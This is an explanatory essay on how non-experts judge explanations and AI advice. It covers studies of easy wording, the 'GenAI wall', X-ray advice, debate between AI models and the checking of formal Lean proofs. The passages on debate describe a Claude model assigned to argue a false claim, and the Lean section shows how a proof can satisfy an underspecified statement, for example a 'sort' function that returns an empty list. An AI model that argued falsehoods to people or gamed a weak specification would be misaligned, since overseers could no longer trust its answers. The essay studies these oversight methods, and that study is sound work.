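An easy explanation can also make people less willing to ask for help. In 2012 the psychologist Lisa Scharrer and colleagues had non-experts read short arguments for claims about medical causes. One version used many technical terms, and the other replaced them with familiar words. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) reports that people who read the easy version agreed more with the claim, were more confident in their own judgment of it, and were less inclined to consult an expert. The claims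 were fictitious, so nobody could have known from another source whether they were true.

Readers can reasonably agree more with an argument they can follow than with one full of unknown words. The confidence is harder to justify, because translating the terms didn't simplify the medical question. Scharrer and colleagues found the same effect in 2017 with real articles and, according to Alex Fradera, 73 participants. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* quotes their suggestion that a simplified account may leave readers with the impression of "a fairly complete picture".

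In other experiments, warning readers that a topic was complex or controversial reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and the effect appeared even when the source was obviously not credible. The 2021 study tested 43 students who firmly believed that people cause climate change. Easy wording made a difference only when a text agreed with this belief. Reading a claim that contradicted it apparently reminded the students how little they knew, even when the wording was simple.

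None of these experiments involved a conversation with an AI model, but a model can put almost anything into familiar words on request. That can be useful, since students learned more from a cardiologist's coherent explanation of endocarditis than from a fragmented one. But a reader's confidence can grow more than their understanding, and the reader can't easily tell the two apart. Writing out the explanation from memory, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did, would expose some of the gaps in the reader's understanding, but it wouldn't show whether the explanation was true.

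### Editing what one doesn't understand

A reader who misunderstands a good answer may also make it worse. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The GenAI Wall Effect* by giving people from three occupations at a large British firm the same work, with or without an AI tool. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) identifies the firm as IG, an online trading business. Participants had to plan and then write an article about investing for the company's website. The web analysts did this regularly, the marketing specialists did related work, and the technology specialists were software developers and data scientists.

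The table shows the average grades out of five for those who had the AI tool.

| Group | People in the study | Plan | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 12 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 26 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 40 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

All three groups planned about equally well with AI, although the web analysts were clearly better without it. When writing the article itself with AI, the marketing specialists did about as well as the web analysts, while the technology specialists scored about half a point lower. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point at which AI stops closing the gap a "GenAI wall".

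In *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, Candelon and Bojinov (2026) use interviews with the participants to explain the difference. The technology specialists treated the article like technical documentation, which should be short and direct. They cut passages they saw as marketing spin, shortened articles that needed to be longer for search engines, and deleted the lines inviting readers to take the next step. One data scientist admitted he had "added random stuff" to make the text sound more like marketing.

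These specialists could see every sentence in the draft but didn't know what some were for, much as a novice physics student sees the spring but not what it implies about energy. They found an outline easier to judge, perhaps because an outline follows a template and has fewer places where a small change does harm.

The comparison with insiders is rough because there were only 12 web analysts, and only some of them had AI. The grades came from the company's own scoring chart, so they measure how well an article met IG's standards, not whether customers read it. Grading the AI's unedited drafts would test more directly whether the technology specialists' changes made them worse. If the unedited drafts scored higher, the specialists would have done better to leave them unchanged.

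### When the advice is always right

Accepting all advice works well only if the advice is good enough. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) asked 223 doctors to diagnose chest X-rays. About half were radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often read X-rays but have little training in it. Each X-ray came with written findings and a proposed diagnosis, which the researchers attributed either to an AI system or to an experienced radiologist. Half of each doctor's cases also had arrows pointing to the part of the image the diagnosis was based on.

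The arrows raised the accuracy of the doctors outside radiology by about 5.7 percentage points. With arrows and advice labelled as coming from an AI, these doctors were right 87 per cent of the time, nearly as often as radiologists who had advice from a supposed human colleague and no arrows (88 per cent). The radiologists improved by 3.4 points with arrows, but this improvement could have been due to chance.

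But all the advice was correct, and the researchers counted a doctor's diagnosis as accurate if it matched the advice. A doctor who accepted every suggestion without opening the X-ray would have scored 100 per cent. The arrows may have helped doctors see the abnormality, or they may simply have made the advice more convincing.

A little algebra shows why the two are hard to separate. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, and that a person either accepts the advice or chooses the other answer. Then

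accuracy = q · a + (1 − q) · (1 − b)

where q is the share of advice that is correct, a is the share of correct advice the person accepts, and b is the share of wrong advice the person accepts. If an explanation makes all advice more persuasive, it raises a and b by the same amount d, and accuracy changes by

q · d − (1 − q) · d = (2q − 1) · d

An explanation can raise people's accuracy without making them better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. If nine pieces of advice in ten are correct, and the explanation makes people accept both kinds ten percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by eight points. If all the advice is correct, as in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, it rises by ten. To find out whether an explanation improves judgment, researchers have to include wrong advice and see whether the explanation widens the gap between people's acceptance rates for correct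 and wrong advice.

Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice in their 2023 study because they wanted to test an ideal case, and because a few obvious errors in the advice on eight X-rays might have led doctors to distrust all of it. They had included wrong advice in an earlier study with the same X-rays, and doctors often failed to reject it. They also cite research in which explanations increased people's reliance on advice even when it was wrong.

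*EduPanel* (2026) is a newer test with both correct and wrong outputs, though its participants were experts. They reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained errors the researchers had planted. The experts agreed much less with the planted errors (2.73 on average) than with correct output (3.85), so they could often tell that something was wrong. Ideally, they would also have changed their own ratings more often when the AI was right, but they did so after 17 per cent of the correct outputs and 21 per cent of the wrong ones. The low figure for wrong outputs isn't necessarily a fault, since an expert who spots an AI's mistake has no reason to change a rating that was already right.

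Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested 192 people without expertise. Each participant got four two-choice questions, one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned an early GPT model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time. When asked directly, it answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

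The participants were right 55 per cent of the time before the conversation and 71 per cent afterwards. Someone who had always accepted the model's direct answer would have scored 75 per cent. Participants were right in 72 of the 192 cases where that answer was wrong, which implies that they went along with it in about 62 per cent of those cases and in about 82 per cent of the cases where it was right:

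0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.38 ≈ 0.71

They could therefore tell good answers from bad ones to some extent, but they rejected too many good ones to benefit from this ability. Not all of the 72 successes were due to judgment. In 20, the model changed its answer during the conversation and supported the correct one. In 40 others, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both.

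Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a model did better than either the model or people alone. On the factual questions, participants did worse when their conversations went beyond one exchange. They may often have answered from their own knowledge when they had it and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, so it would offer less protection as models improve.

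### Hearing the other side

A novice who can't find the flaw in an answer might recognise it when someone else points it out. This is the idea behind debate, a method in which two AI models argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge statements with the help of AI models, on scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who believes that these aircraft never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research. In the debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended this false statement about the policy, and another argued, correctly, that the policy had restricted an existing market. Each copy had three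 turns of up to 100 words. Other participants instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

People who read a debate went from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct, a statistically significant change. Those who had a single adviser went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which was not significant. But these percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people, and the difference between their final scores could be due to chance. The debate group also started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve.

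*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) provides firmer evidence. People's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after hearing from a single adviser. Here the difference between the two methods was statistically significant.

In both experiments, the second model could supply information the judge lacked, such as the fact that supersonic airliners were already on the market. The researchers had made sure of this by choosing two statements, one of them true, and assigning a model to defend each. But someone with a headache who has been told "migraine" doesn't know that the alternative worth debating is bleeding around the brain. If the second model argues for tension headache instead, the patient still doesn't hear the case for bleeding.

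In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants read arguments for both answers before they questioned the model. They moved less towards the model's direct answer than the other participants did, and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the analysis found no reliable benefit. On average, the probabilities they stated were further from the truth than those of the others.

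Most of the model's answers were right, so by the formula above, overall accuracy should have fallen if the arguments had only made people more reluctant to accept any answer. It didn't fall, which is weak evidence that the arguments helped some people find the flaw, but the difference of four percentage points could equally be due to chance.

Other novices seem to be less useful than a second model. Carro and colleagues had small groups of participants discuss the question after reading the debate, and their accuracy hardly changed (63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 after). People who lack the same knowledge may have little to add once the debate has brought out the main points. Taking a vote without discussion worked about as well.

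*When does debate help a weak judge?* distinguishes between using a critique to verify something and taking it as testimony. These scores can't show which of the two a judge did. A person can look up whether supersonic airliners were already on the market, for example. But someone who thinks that one debater sounds better informed is relying on that debater's word, and could be persuaded by a better debater for the wrong side.

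Even scientists accept criticisms on trust outside their own specialty. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts assessed AI-written reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Some marked a criticism as correct while noting that it seemed reasonable or valid to them but that they weren't experts in the procedure it concerned.

### Checking steps and noticing omissions

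A mistake is easiest to find when the solution states it. The student who set a falling block's weight equal to the force of the spring made no mistake in any single line, but he left out the block's motion. A novice who asked an AI model about each line would get only reassuring replies, because no line mentions the motion.

A second model could help by stating what is missing. Once it has written "the block hasn't stopped yet", the omission has become a claim, and the novice can test it. Conservation of energy gives the block's speed v at the compression y that the student calculated:

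½ · M · v² = M · g · (h + y) − ½ · k · y²

With the earlier figures (M = 2 kilograms, h = 0.8 metres, k = 1,000 newtons per metre and y = 0.02 metres), the right-hand side is 16.4 − 0.2 = 16.2 joules, so the block is moving at about four metres per second at the point where the student takes it to be at rest. A novice who couldn't do this calculation might still be convinced by the simpler objection that the height of the fall doesn't appear in the answer.

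But every solution leaves out a great deal. This one also ignores air resistance, the mass of the spring and the heat produced when the block lands. If a model lists many such omissions, the novice still has to decide which of them change the answer, and that again requires a good representation of the problem. The psychology students with the ECG checklist had much the same difficulty.

Checking the steps can even do harm if it raises confidence in an incomplete answer. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in a model's answers, including wrong ones, after researching them online. One possible reason is that people look up what an answer states and, if it all turns out to be true, may not ask what it left out.

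Researchers could test this by preparing two kinds of faulty answer, one with a false step and one missing a necessary consideration, and asking novices to find the faults with a model's help. Planted errors like those in *EduPanel* are a good start, but a reviewer who can spot a wrong rating may still overlook a missing reason.

The extreme case is in mathematics, where a mathematician or an AI model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then checks that every step follows from the ones before. If the proof passes, nobody needs to understand the steps to know that the formal statement is true, so a novice could accept a proof thousands of pages long without trusting whoever wrote it.

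Someone still has to know whether the formal statement says what people meant. Suppose a company wants proof that a program f sorts lists of numbers, and an AI model proves this statement:

for every list x, the numbers in f(x) are in increasing order

The proof may be flawless, but a program that throws away the list and returns an empty one also satisfies the statement, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The statement needs a second condition:

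for every list x, f(x) contains the same numbers as x, each the same number of times

A programmer would probably notice that this condition was missing. A novice who reads only the first statement may find it clear and agree that sorting means putting things in order. Rechecking the proof by computer won't reveal the omission, because the computer only checks whether the proof is valid for the statement it receives.

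Formal definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. In Lean, subtracting five from three gives zero if both are natural numbers (whole numbers from zero up), because the result must also be a natural number. A statement about subtraction can therefore look familiar but mean something else. The reader has far less to judge than with an ordinary proof, perhaps a page of definitions and one sentence, but must know the subject well enough to say what that page should contain.
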